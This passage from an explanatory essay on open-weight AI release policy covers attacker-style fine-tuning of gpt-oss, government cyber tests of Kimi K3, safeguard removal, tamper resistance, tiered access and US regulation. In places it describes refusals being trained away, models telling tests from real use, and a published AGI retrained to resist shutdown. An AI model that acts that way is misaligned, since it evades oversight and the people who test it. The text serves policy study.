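After ten releases the rate is 25%, even though every developer has kept to the rule. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) warned about this kind of drift and advised developers to consider absolute danger as well. With a ceiling of 15%, for example, the sixth release would fail.

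Once any developer has published a model above a ceiling, holding back an equally capable one protects hardly anybody, so a ceiling needs to bind nearly every developer near the frontier. A company acting alone can reasonably consider only marginal risk, meaning the risk its own release would add. But marginal risk is a poor guide for a government, which has to care about the total. A government could instead compare every model with what people could download on a fixed date, and move the date only when defences improved. Tse and colleagues similarly tie their thresholds to how well society can absorb harm, which depends partly on whether companies that sell DNA check their customers' orders.

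### Testing gpt-oss as an attacker might alter it

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the finished model refused dangerous requests. That rate is a poor guide to what happens after release, because other people can train the refusals away. Before gpt-oss was published in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI made dangerous versions of it. They imagined an attacker with good engineers, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They produced one version that almost never refused, then trained others further to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

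OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company tested whether an attacker could raise the model to what it calls "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also tested whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

For comparison, Wallace and colleagues ran biology tests on open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. They also used o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below High.

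| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons | One point better | About level with the best |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
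| Outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | About level | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Hacking competitions | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both failed unless given hints | Not compared |

Extra training in hacking made little difference. Most of the model's mistakes were not specific to hacking: it misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and gave up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 tries per problem to solve three-quarters of the professional-level competition problems. An attacker might be able to make that many tries on a private machine, but on a live network someone would probably notice.

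OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in either field. On most biology tests, some existing open model already did about as well as the version OpenAI planned to publish. Wallace and colleagues write that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability, and that their findings contributed to the decision to go ahead.

The tests probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead over other open models, because Wallace and colleagues didn't alter those models in the same way. But they may have underestimated what a determined attacker could achieve with more specialist data or better software around the model. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although it brought in SecureBio and published an outline of its methods. The hacking result has become outdated fastest, because general clumsiness held gpt-oss back and newer models are much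 less clumsy. The tests are therefore no longer evidence that open models are poor hackers.

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the documentation for ten of the most-downloaded model families of 2025. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported any test of a deliberately altered model, though other developers may have run such tests without reporting them. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) covers 37 families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four of the evaluation standards the paper proposes, and most met none.

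### What two governments found in Kimi K3

Governments can also test a model before its weights are published, if they act early enough. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

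The agencies used two main tests. ExploitBench tests whether a model can build working attacks that exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June. But K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

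The other test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI had already tried on GLM-5.2. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

One success in ten attempts is weak evidence, compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. If the true rate is 10%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The network was easier to attack than most real ones, since it had no active defenders and its builders had deliberately left a way through. The testers also gave K3 its initial foothold. The tests could still understate what K3 can do, because UK AISI and CAISI report no tests of a version trained further for hacking. Such training did little for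 gpt-oss, but that may not hold for a more capable model.

The agencies emphasised that K3 was significantly worse than the best closed models. That is reassuring if an attacker could otherwise use those models freely, but the agencies tested the American ones with their safeguards switched off, and the public versions have them on. K3 got six steps further in the network attack than the models people could already download.

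Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The agencies hadn't said what result would have been too dangerous, so it is hard to see what finding could have changed the outcome. A developer that judges its next model by marginal risk can now use K3 as the baseline instead of GLM-5.2.

### Whether safeguards survive publication

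A developer whose model turns out to be dangerous can try to make it safer and test it again. Filters that screen requests and answers may prevent accidents, but they won't stop a determined attacker, who can run the model without them. Training a model to refuse isn't much more effective. Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counts about 7,000 open models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed.

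Researchers have therefore tried to keep models from learning dangerous knowledge. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first searched the text for terms associated with biological threats. In the stricter version, they dropped every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the total. In a gentler version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last part of training, and those it classified as harmless were kept. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

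The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge. On questions about biological threats, they did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material by training them on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models substantially resisted this training through 10,000 steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights). Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, had withstood less than a tenth as much further training.

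O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't a lot in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and anyone able to do that could continue for longer. The researchers think good training material would be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The fairly harmless research collection they used and its test questions had cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

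There are other reasons for doubt:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance in a scientific paper. Another defence reduced this problem, but no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood every attack.
- Their models were small, and their questions tested factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out a project.
- OpenAI had filtered the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount taken from several biology collections. Even so, Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model that hadn't had its biology data cut in that way.

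The gpt-oss result may only mean that a model can learn biology from half as many documents. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work, depending on how developers do it. It seems to work best for removing knowledge of a whole scientific field, and badly for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't depend on particular facts. Nobody yet knows whether it can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. This matters because hacking is the danger that governments tested in K3.

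Tamper resistance is meant to make a finished model hard to retrain for harmful purposes. Its inventors often report that their defences survive training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attack these defences, even the best last only several hundred steps. Inventors tend to test against the few kinds of attack they had in mind, so their defences may fail against others. Some defences also make the model worse at ordinary tasks. Tse and colleagues add that methods for making a model "unlearn" knowledge often hide it without removing it, so even a little unrelated training can bring it back. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models didn't recover the missing knowledge when trained on unrelated text.

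Claims about tamper resistance are also hard to compare, because each group of researchers chooses its own attacks and metrics. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. Common tests should at least make it harder for a developer to advertise a defence that works only under favourable conditions.

A breakable safeguard is still useful if removing it costs more than the likely attackers can pay. But only one attacker has to pay, because others can then copy the modified model as easily as the original. A safeguard that costs $100,000 to remove would deter a lone amateur, but only until a wealthier group removed it and shared the result. Developers therefore need to judge a safeguard by whether it would stop the most capable actor who might republish the model, a much harder standard than most published defences have met.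 Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reasonably argues for combining better safeguards with a more resilient society and clear limits on what developers may release.

### Deciding when the evidence is incomplete

Tse and colleagues use the results to place a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining danger is broadly acceptable even if other people alter the model to cause harm, and the developer may publish its weights. In the yellow zone, the danger is tolerable only with precautions, so the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, its developer has to rely on other measures, such as better defences or action by hosting sites.

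By these standards, gpt-oss was plausibly green in August 2025. Kimi K3 is harder to place. It could sometimes take over a weakly defended network, and its safeguards didn't prevent this, which looks like a reason for caution. But someone who thinks most real networks are better defended could still call it green. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement and give no formula, so two developers could put the same model in different zones, and a developer with a launch date to meet will be tempted to choose the zone that lets it launch on time.

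Z.AI was more cautious with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It let vetted security partners examine the model first, then widened access through its servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

Even honest testers can miss a danger. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

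A simple calculation shows what a clean result is worth. Suppose that 10% of models at some level of ability are truly dangerous, and that testers catch 80% of those and never raise a false alarm. The chance that a model is dangerous even though it passed is then:

(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2.2%

So passing cuts the chance from 10% to about 2%. That might be acceptable for a closed model, which its developer can withdraw if problems appear. For open weights, it depends on how bad the harm could be. A 2% chance of more email fraud is much less serious than a 2% chance of helping someone start a pandemic. Kapoor and colleagues point out that marginal risk alone isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of releasing it and the drawbacks of withholding it.

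### What such tests can say about an AGI

These tests work best when the harm would come from a task that somebody wants done. Testers can write the task down, score the model's attempts and compare them with an expert's. Loss of control, in which a system pursues aims that nobody intended and people can't stop it, is much harder to test for. Testers would need to know how the system behaves when it detects no oversight, but Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

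Methods for assessing open weights have so far mostly left out this danger. Kapoor and colleagues don't consider AI takeover, which they call speculative. OpenAI treats self-improvement as a third category of serious danger, alongside biology and hacking, but Wallace and colleagues didn't try to maximise it in gpt-oss because they thought the model was far below OpenAI's "High" threshold. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse than closed ones, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears.

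That argument is weak when applied to AGI, though it may be fair for today's models. The owner of a closed AGI could at least try to shut it down. Once the weights were public, someone could retrain a copy to pursue different aims or to resist shutdown, and the developer's earlier tests would be a poor guide to how that copy behaves. If the first good evidence came from a published AGI, it would come too late to affect the decision to publish.

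Testers also can't foresee what other people will build around a model. Better software alone raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, and people may invent more of it after testing ends. Wallace and colleagues say they didn't try more elaborate arrangements, in which a model delegates work to copies of itself. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting after any important change to a model or its tools. Once weights are public, a new test can at least warn defenders.

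The first step, naming the threats, gets harder as models become more general. OpenAI could concentrate on two fields because it expected the worst misuse there. An AGI could do many things that nobody had thought to list as dangerous, and Kapoor and colleagues concede that their method can't account for unknown threats. Testers could partly make up for this by measuring abilities that many kinds of harm require, such as working reliably for days without help. Gpt-oss didn't become a good hacker because it lacked that kind of competence, so rapid improvement in it might be a sign of several dangers at once.

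People could also use a published AGI to design a more capable successor. Testers could measure how good the AGI was at AI research, but they couldn't test a successor that didn't exist yet.

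## Choosing what to release, to whom and when

A developer who decides that a model is too dangerous to publish outright can still open some parts of the system, give some people more access than others, or start closed and open up later. On a Carnegie Council podcast, Elizabeth Seger of the British think tank Demos complained that people discuss openness as if every system had to be fully open or fully closed, as if one answer had to fit every model, and as if that answer had to be permanent.

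| Arrangement | Benefit of openness it keeps | Control it preserves | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening some components | Public scrutiny, shared safety methods | Over the model itself | Developer |
| Staged release | Wide use, after a wait | The chance to stop before the last stage | Developer |
| Delayed release | All of them, after a wait | Time for defenders to prepare | Developer |
| Structured access | Outside research and audits | Power to identify users and cut them off | Developer, or a committee it doesn't run |
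| Restrictive licence | Private use and modification | Over companies that obey the law | Developer, then the courts |
| Tiers tied to evidence | Full openness for safer models | Over the most dangerous models | Independent body or government, in most proposals |
| Shared ownership | A share of profits and votes | Over the weights | Shareholders and the host government |

### Opening some parts of a system

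In *Clopen AI*, the AI safety researcher Krakovna (2016) starts from Bostrom's view that goals and plans are safer to publish than technical work. She adds that, within technical work, papers and data are safer to publish than code, because it is hard to rebuild a working system from a description.

For AGI, she suggested publishing the code for the objective function, which defines the system's goal, and withholding the code that makes the system good at achieving it. The public could then check the goal without learning how to build the system. This suited the systems people imagined in 2016 better than it suits language models, which learn their behaviour from huge amounts of text and many judgements of their answers. The closest equivalent now is the written rules that some companies train their models to follow. Outsiders can read the rules, but they need access to the model to check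 whether it follows them.

Safety tools are easier to share. OpenAI has released gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of models that check text against a written safety policy. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports a different order of release, suggested by a technical developer interviewed for the study: papers and the general design first, then access through a server, and finally the weights and guardrails. That order makes sense for preventing misuse, since a paper helps a criminal very little, but less sense for slowing a race, because rival laboratories most want the design. There is also little reason to delay releasing the guardrails.

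Seger points out that most of the harm from open release comes from the weights, while many of the benefits depend on other components, such as the training code and records of how developers made their choices. Releasing only the weights, as most developers do, therefore creates most of the danger and omits much of what researchers want. But releasing only the other components wouldn't help a hospital that wants to run a model on its own machines, because it needs the weights to do that.

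A developer that opens only some components also chooses which ones, so it can publish its flattering test results and withhold the rest. Krakovna concedes that outsiders would find it hard to verify how much a company was sharing. She proposed that the leading companies agree on common guidelines for what to publish, which would at least make omissions easier to notice.

### Releasing a model in steps

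OpenAI made the best-known attempt at staged release with GPT-2, which it announced in February 2019. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It published the 355-million-weight version in May, the 774-million-weight version in August and the full 1.5-billion-weight model in November. In the meantime, it shared larger versions with a few outside research groups.

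Researchers at Cornell University, one of those groups, surveyed readers, who rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 they gave the next smaller version. Another group, of terrorism researchers, showed that someone could fine-tune GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the model's text, though the company considered it too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, but it could not see what people did with the versions they had downloaded.

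OpenAI also learned that it had little control over how long the full-sized model stayed unavailable. In August 2019 two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of it, made with about $50,000 worth of computing. After that, OpenAI was withholding something that people could get elsewhere. Since GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, nobody found out whether OpenAI would have stopped releasing larger versions if an intermediate one had alarmed it.

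More recent proposals change the kind of access from stage to stage and keep the model the same. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from an American developer that publishes weights, describes possible stages:

- Vetted defenders use the model through a server, so that they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have it. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview.
- Vetted defenders fine-tune the model on the developer's machines, for example to build systems that detect attacks.
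- Vetted safety researchers examine and alter its internal workings.
- The public uses the model while the developer watches for abuse.
- The developer publishes the weights.

In the second stage, which is the newest idea, the customer supplies the data and the training program. The developer keeps the weights, so it can still close a customer's account. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has a commercial reason to recommend it, but the arrangement gives customers much of what they want from open weights.

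Monitoring a release stage shows only what the users in that stage do. If one user in 10,000 would attempt something seriously harmful, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of including at least one such person, while a trial with 30,000 has a 95% chance. A trial restricted to vetted defenders leaves out the people whose behaviour worries the developer. The early stages are therefore good for preparing defences and finding faults, but only the public stage provides much evidence about misuse.

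Thinking Machines insists that the stages needn't end in publication. But it hasn't yet worked out what evidence should move a model to the next stage or halt it. Without those criteria, a developer can take a model through every stage on schedule, regardless of what it learns about the model along the way.

### Waiting before publishing

A developer can also delay releasing the weights after it finishes testing. On 14 August 2026, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and said it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

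Z.AI writes on the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, that its cybersecurity abilities developed faster than expected as the company scaled up the later stages of training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article that favours open weights, reports that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than twice GLM-5.2's score. Z.AI had trained the model to find flaws, and it also became much better at exploiting them.

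Z.AI let security partners test the model and opened a public ledger of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 of the flaws were critical or highly serious. The ledger is a good example of sharing what a model produces before sharing the model itself.

Two weeks is long enough to retest a model but short for repairing the world's software. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, has long given software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Many users install a fix weeks or months after it appears. OpenAI's Greg Brockman warned on 17 August that open-weight models with hacking skills near the best available would probably speed up attacks considerably. He was talking about a competitor's product, but the time needed for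 repairs is a problem regardless of who points it out.

Some developers delay releasing a model openly until better models exist, rather than until defences improve. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) notes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than the best closed models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later. Waiting keeps the leading developer ahead and gives defenders stronger tools than attackers have. It protects much less against biological weapons, because an older model can still help someone make them after better models exist.

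A delay is only a formality unless the developer names what it is waiting for, such as repairs to the most widely used programs, and checks that it has happened. Even then, the delay helps only until another developer publishes an equally good model.

### Access for researchers and auditors

Structured access lets chosen people work with a model in ways the public can't. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) uses medical research as a template. UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on half a million volunteers, gives data to researchers who apply, state their purpose and accept security rules. A developer could likewise let verified researchers download a model. For riskier models or less trusted people, it could provide a sandbox, a closed computing environment where users can run experiments but can't copy the weights.

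The sandbox is much safer. If 50 laboratories each hold a copy, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing it, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 40%. Meta's first LLaMA leaked after Meta released it only to researchers, so such a restriction should be considered little more than a delay, unless the researchers are few and their security is excellent.

Access through a server isn't completely safe either. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed GPT-4's protections using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. But OpenAI could at least detect such an attempt and close the account.

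The developer usually decides which researchers get access, and may prefer those who are unlikely to embarrass it. An outside committee or a government testing institute could choose them instead. The terms of access would also have to let researchers publish unfavorable findings, or the public would lose the main benefit of their work.

Gatekeepers can also refuse defenders during an emergency. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with the help of leading American AI models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, Axios reports. It used GLM-5.2 instead, because it could download the weights. An access scheme for defenders therefore needs to approve them before an emergency, since they won't have time to apply during one.

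### Licences that restrict use

A licence leaves the weights public and forbids certain uses. People can still run and change the model privately, and the developer needs no servers, staff or committees to control access.

To enforce a licence, the developer has to learn of the breach, identify the person responsible, find a court with power over that person and win. A criminal group can hide the breach or its identity, and a foreign army can stay out of the court's reach. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but in 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military model from Llama. Özcan and colleagues use this case to argue that licences give little practical security. There is also some doubt whether copyright protects weights, which could weaken a developer's claim against someone who never agreed to the licence.

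Licences do influence companies that have a legal department and a reputation to protect, and these companies serve many of the people who use large open models. According to *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the GLM-5.3 licence allows commercial use and requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service to outsiders. Such a term could make the largest cloud companies check what they host, but it exempts any hosting company with revenue below that threshold.

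### Tiers tied to evidence of safety

Staged release, delays and vetted access work better as parts of a rule that specifies when each applies. In a paper finished in July 2025 and recirculated in February 2026, Özcan and colleagues, writing for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, want openness to increase with demonstrated safety. Most models could stay fully open. A model that exceeds a danger threshold but is valuable to science would go only to verified researchers or into a sandbox. A model that nobody can release safely would stay closed.

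Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to write the thresholds and the test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biological weapons. The developer would then present a safety case, a structured argument that links a precise claim about the model to evidence for it. They consider formal international standards too slow for the immediate problem, so they want the institutes to coordinate with one another first.

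They were responding to a real inconsistency. In May 2025 Anthropic put extra protections on Claude Opus 4 because it might help people make weapons of mass destruction. The same month, DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on an index of general ability. R1 may still have been less dangerous, because general ability isn't the same as the ability to help make weapons. But nobody outside the two companies could compare them. As Transformer puts it, release depends solely on the developers' judgement. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that in December 2026 DeepSeek published a risk framework that restricts the release of those weights in some circumstances.

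Neither "Beyond the Binary" nor Tse and colleagues give numerical thresholds, but Tse and colleagues do say how testing should vary with a model's capability relative to the best closed models. A model that exceeds them should get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. A model level with them should go through standard tests, and one well below them needs only a simplified check. This keeps the burden off small developers, but as the frontier advances, models well below it could be dangerous and still get only the simplified check.

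Toh and Jain are more specific about who may have what. Their lowest tier, for learning, has open weights and anonymous users. Their middle tier, for research and business, requires registration and closer monitoring as models become more capable. In their top tier, only approved organisations use the model, and nobody can download it. They rate each system from 1 to 3 on four scales and keep the highest rating:

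tier = max(capability, autonomy, consequences in its field, intended use and safety record)

Under this scheme, a developer can't get a powerful model into the lowest tier by calling it a teaching aid. But the scheme's autonomy scale moves any system towards the top tier if it works for long periods with authority to act on its own, which describes most strong models on sale in late 2026. Applied strictly, the scheme would end the open release of nearly all of them, including some that have done little harm so far.

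Toh and Jain compare the options for who classifies models. Developers can classify their own models quickly but nobody checks them, while governments have authority but move slowly. Toh and Jain recommend that independent bodies certify each model using criteria set by an international organisation, as the Internet Engineering Task Force sets the internet's technical standards. But companies adopt internet standards voluntarily because their products won't connect otherwise. A developer gains nothing commercially from accepting a stricter tier, so a government would have to make the certificates compulsory.

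### A release decision worked through

In a hypothetical example, an independent institute must decide how a developer may release a model called Heron. The thresholds are also invented, because published proposals give no numbers. The institute tests a version of Heron from which the developer has removed the refusals, as an attacker might.

| Test | Publish weights now | Offer hosted access now, publish weights later | Vetted users only, no weights |
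|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a simulated company network that succeed | Under 10% | 10–40% | Over 40% |
| Novices who complete a biology planning exercise with its help | Under 10% | – | 10% or more |

The most restrictive result applies, as in Toh and Jain's scheme. If Heron is in the middle column, the developer may publish its weights once defenders have had closed models with equal hacking ability for six months.

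Heron completes 3 of 20 network attacks, or 15%. With its help, 7% of novices complete the biology exercise. In hacking, it is four months behind the best closed models. That lag is realistic, because CAISI and AISI both put GLM-5.2 about four months behind in hacking.

The hacking result puts Heron in the middle column, and the biology result doesn't change that. Defenders have already had four of their six months, so the developer may offer Heron through its servers now and publish the weights in two months.

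Now change one number. Suppose that 12% of novices complete the biology exercise, and everything else stays the same. Heron moves to the last column, and the developer may not publish the weights at all. The middle column is empty for biology because six months of warning helps people repair software but does little to protect a population from a new virus. The institute could reconsider if defences improved, for instance if every company that sells DNA checked its orders, but it couldn't name a date. (A change in the lag would have mattered less. With a lag of one month, the developer would wait five months instead of two.)

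Five percentage points separate publication in two months from no publication, so the measurements need to be more precise than these. Three successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. A model with a true success rate of 20% would have a 7% chance of succeeding fewer than two times in 20 attempts, and so of being judged safe to publish now. The institute could easily reduce such errors by running 200 attempts, but testing more novices would take much longer.

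The choice of framework matters at least as much as the numbers, because people who agree that release should depend on evidence can reach opposite decisions from the same evidence. Thinking Machines relied mainly on marginal risk when it released its Inkling models. By that standard, Heron could come out immediately if people could already download a model about as good at hacking. Toh and Jain would probably forbid publication in both versions of the example, since Heron can carry out a long attack by itself.

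### Whether tiers entrench the companies at the top

Many supporters of open models object that access tiers give the best AI to companies and people who already have power. AI Frontiers warns of "a new form of digital feudalism" if the most capable models stay behind paywalls. A large company can pay for months of testing and for lawyers to dispute its tier, while a start-up or a university may be unable to do either. Whoever grants access also gains influence over applicants, and could favour national champions or reject critics of the government.

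Seger replies that a well-placed threshold has the opposite effect on competition. Only developers who spend enormous sums on training would cross it, and they can pay for the tests. Smaller developers would be exempt, so the rule would restrain the leaders and give others a chance to catch up. This answers the complaint about testing costs fairly well, as long as someone raises the threshold when large training runs become cheap. It doesn't help a small company that depends on adapting another developer's frontier weights, because that company loses access to the model even though it pays for no tests.

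Toh and Jain admit that restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands. They would manage this with a generous middle tier and by giving outside researchers and auditors access to the top tier. It would also be harder for a gatekeeper to reject applicants because it dislikes them if it had to publish its criteria, decide by a deadline, give reasons and face an appeal. Several gatekeepers in different countries would be harder to capture than one, though developers would then look for the most lenient one.

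No procedure for deciding who gets access can remove the problem, because the restriction is meant to exclude people. Özcan and colleagues ask whether some models will become too capable for any form of openness to be safe, so that most of the world never gets access to them. They think this may be the safest course, especially if many governments agree to it. People who want openness to spread power care most about AGI, but almost any scheme would put an AGI in its top tier, so tiers would help them least with AGI.

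### Sharing ownership instead of weights

Those people might instead accept shares in the company that owns the AGI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that people, funds and governments worldwide buy their shares. The companies could keep the weights closed. The host country, presumably the United States, would regulate the companies for safety but promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. Governments might also agree on further safety rules.

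Bostrom wants to use property law because it is old, familiar and already has powerful defenders. If a rival state's officials and pension funds own part of an American AGI company, that state has something to lose from sabotaging it and a little less reason to race. He doesn't expect China to give up its own projects in return for a stake, except perhaps if everyone came to see racing as extremely dangerous.

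Bostrom compares his plan with an American government project using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal shares in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because Americans are 4.2% of the world's people. He estimates that the world's shareholdings have a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. By this measure, buying and selling shares distributes AGI more equally than nationalisation, though both are extremely unequal. He concedes that people in poor countries would each have very little influence, and hopes that charities and those countries' governments will buy shares on their behalf.

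The company can also separate profits from voting power. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote, some ten and some 1,000, and founders and other key parties might hold the 1,000-vote shares. If they owned 1% of all shares and everyone else owned one-vote shares, they would have 1,000 votes for every 99 held by others, or 91% of the total. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrative, and he wants votes widely spread. But existing owners would have to agree to any such plan, and they have strong reason to keep control.

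The host government would also keep a great deal of power. It could block products, halt development or stop the company from selling its best systems abroad. Bostrom expects regulation to be too slow for AGI and thinks officials may have to work inside the company. In the single-company version, governments might even obstruct its competitors. Owning a few shares would do little to reassure someone who fears an alliance between one company and one state.

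Whether shared ownership is enough therefore depends on why someone wants openness. It could satisfy people who mainly want a fair part of the wealth, if they can afford shares or someone buys shares for them. People who want a say in how AGI develops would get a vote, though usually a tiny one. It doesn't help people who want to use AGI without asking permission, because the company can still refuse to serve its shareholders.

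Bostrom suggests that the company could give outsiders a more physical kind of power by building many of its data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke its promises. He also imagines a lock that would let several parties acting together, say any five of nine countries, disable essential hardware. Unlike published weights, this would strengthen a development control, because the countries with keys could enforce a pause. The keys would let them stop an AGI but not run one.

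## Writing rules for open releases in the United States and the European Union

Bostrom's plan depends on a host government whose rules foreign investors can trust. The United States, the most likely host, has changed its approach to open weights several times since 2024, while the European Union has kept one law and phased it in. Lawmakers in both places find open releases hard to regulate because most of their legal tools work on a company that still controls its product, and a developer gives up that control when it publishes weights.

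### What Washington tried before 2026

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, published a report on open weights. The agency judged the evidence too thin either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It therefore advised the government not to restrict publication for now, but to gather evidence about the risks and be ready to act if they grew. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned the report. CAISI's tests of Kimi K3 in July 2026 resemble the monitoring the agency wanted, except that nobody had decided in advance which results would call for action.

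A week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to control closed weights. The Commerce Department issued an export rule that mostly concerned chips but also required licences for sending some model weights abroad. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the rule covered models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, counting later fine-tuning, and excluded published weights. American export regulations generally exempt published material, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects this exemption with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

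Because of the exclusion, an American company would have needed a licence to send its best weights to one customer in most countries, but not to post them for the whole world. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that, under the rule, the threshold for licensing closed models would rise as developers published stronger open-weight models. This made sense, because restricting a closed model protects little if people can download a better one, but it also let any developer, including one in China, loosen American controls by publishing a strong enough model.

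The rule's control on weights had little practical effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 explicitly supported open models, arguing that they had geostrategic value because they could become the standard in business and research worldwide. It left the decision to release a model to the developer, and told agencies to help start-ups and academics get computing power and to encourage small businesses to adopt open models. It also called for tighter controls on chips and for tests of frontier models for national-security risks. The administration was thus trying to restrict the chips used for training while leaving developers free to release their models, which is a coherent way to combine control with openness. But the plan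 set no level of capability at which its support for open models would stop.

### California's two bills

California came closer to regulating open developers directly. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

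Legislators had limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, after open-source developers objected that they couldn't shut down anyone else's. The bill still burdened them by requiring developers to guard against harm from modified versions. Responsibility passed to whoever modified the model only if they spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. Since removing Llama 2's safeguards had cost about $200, the original developer would have remained responsible for nearly every dangerous copy.

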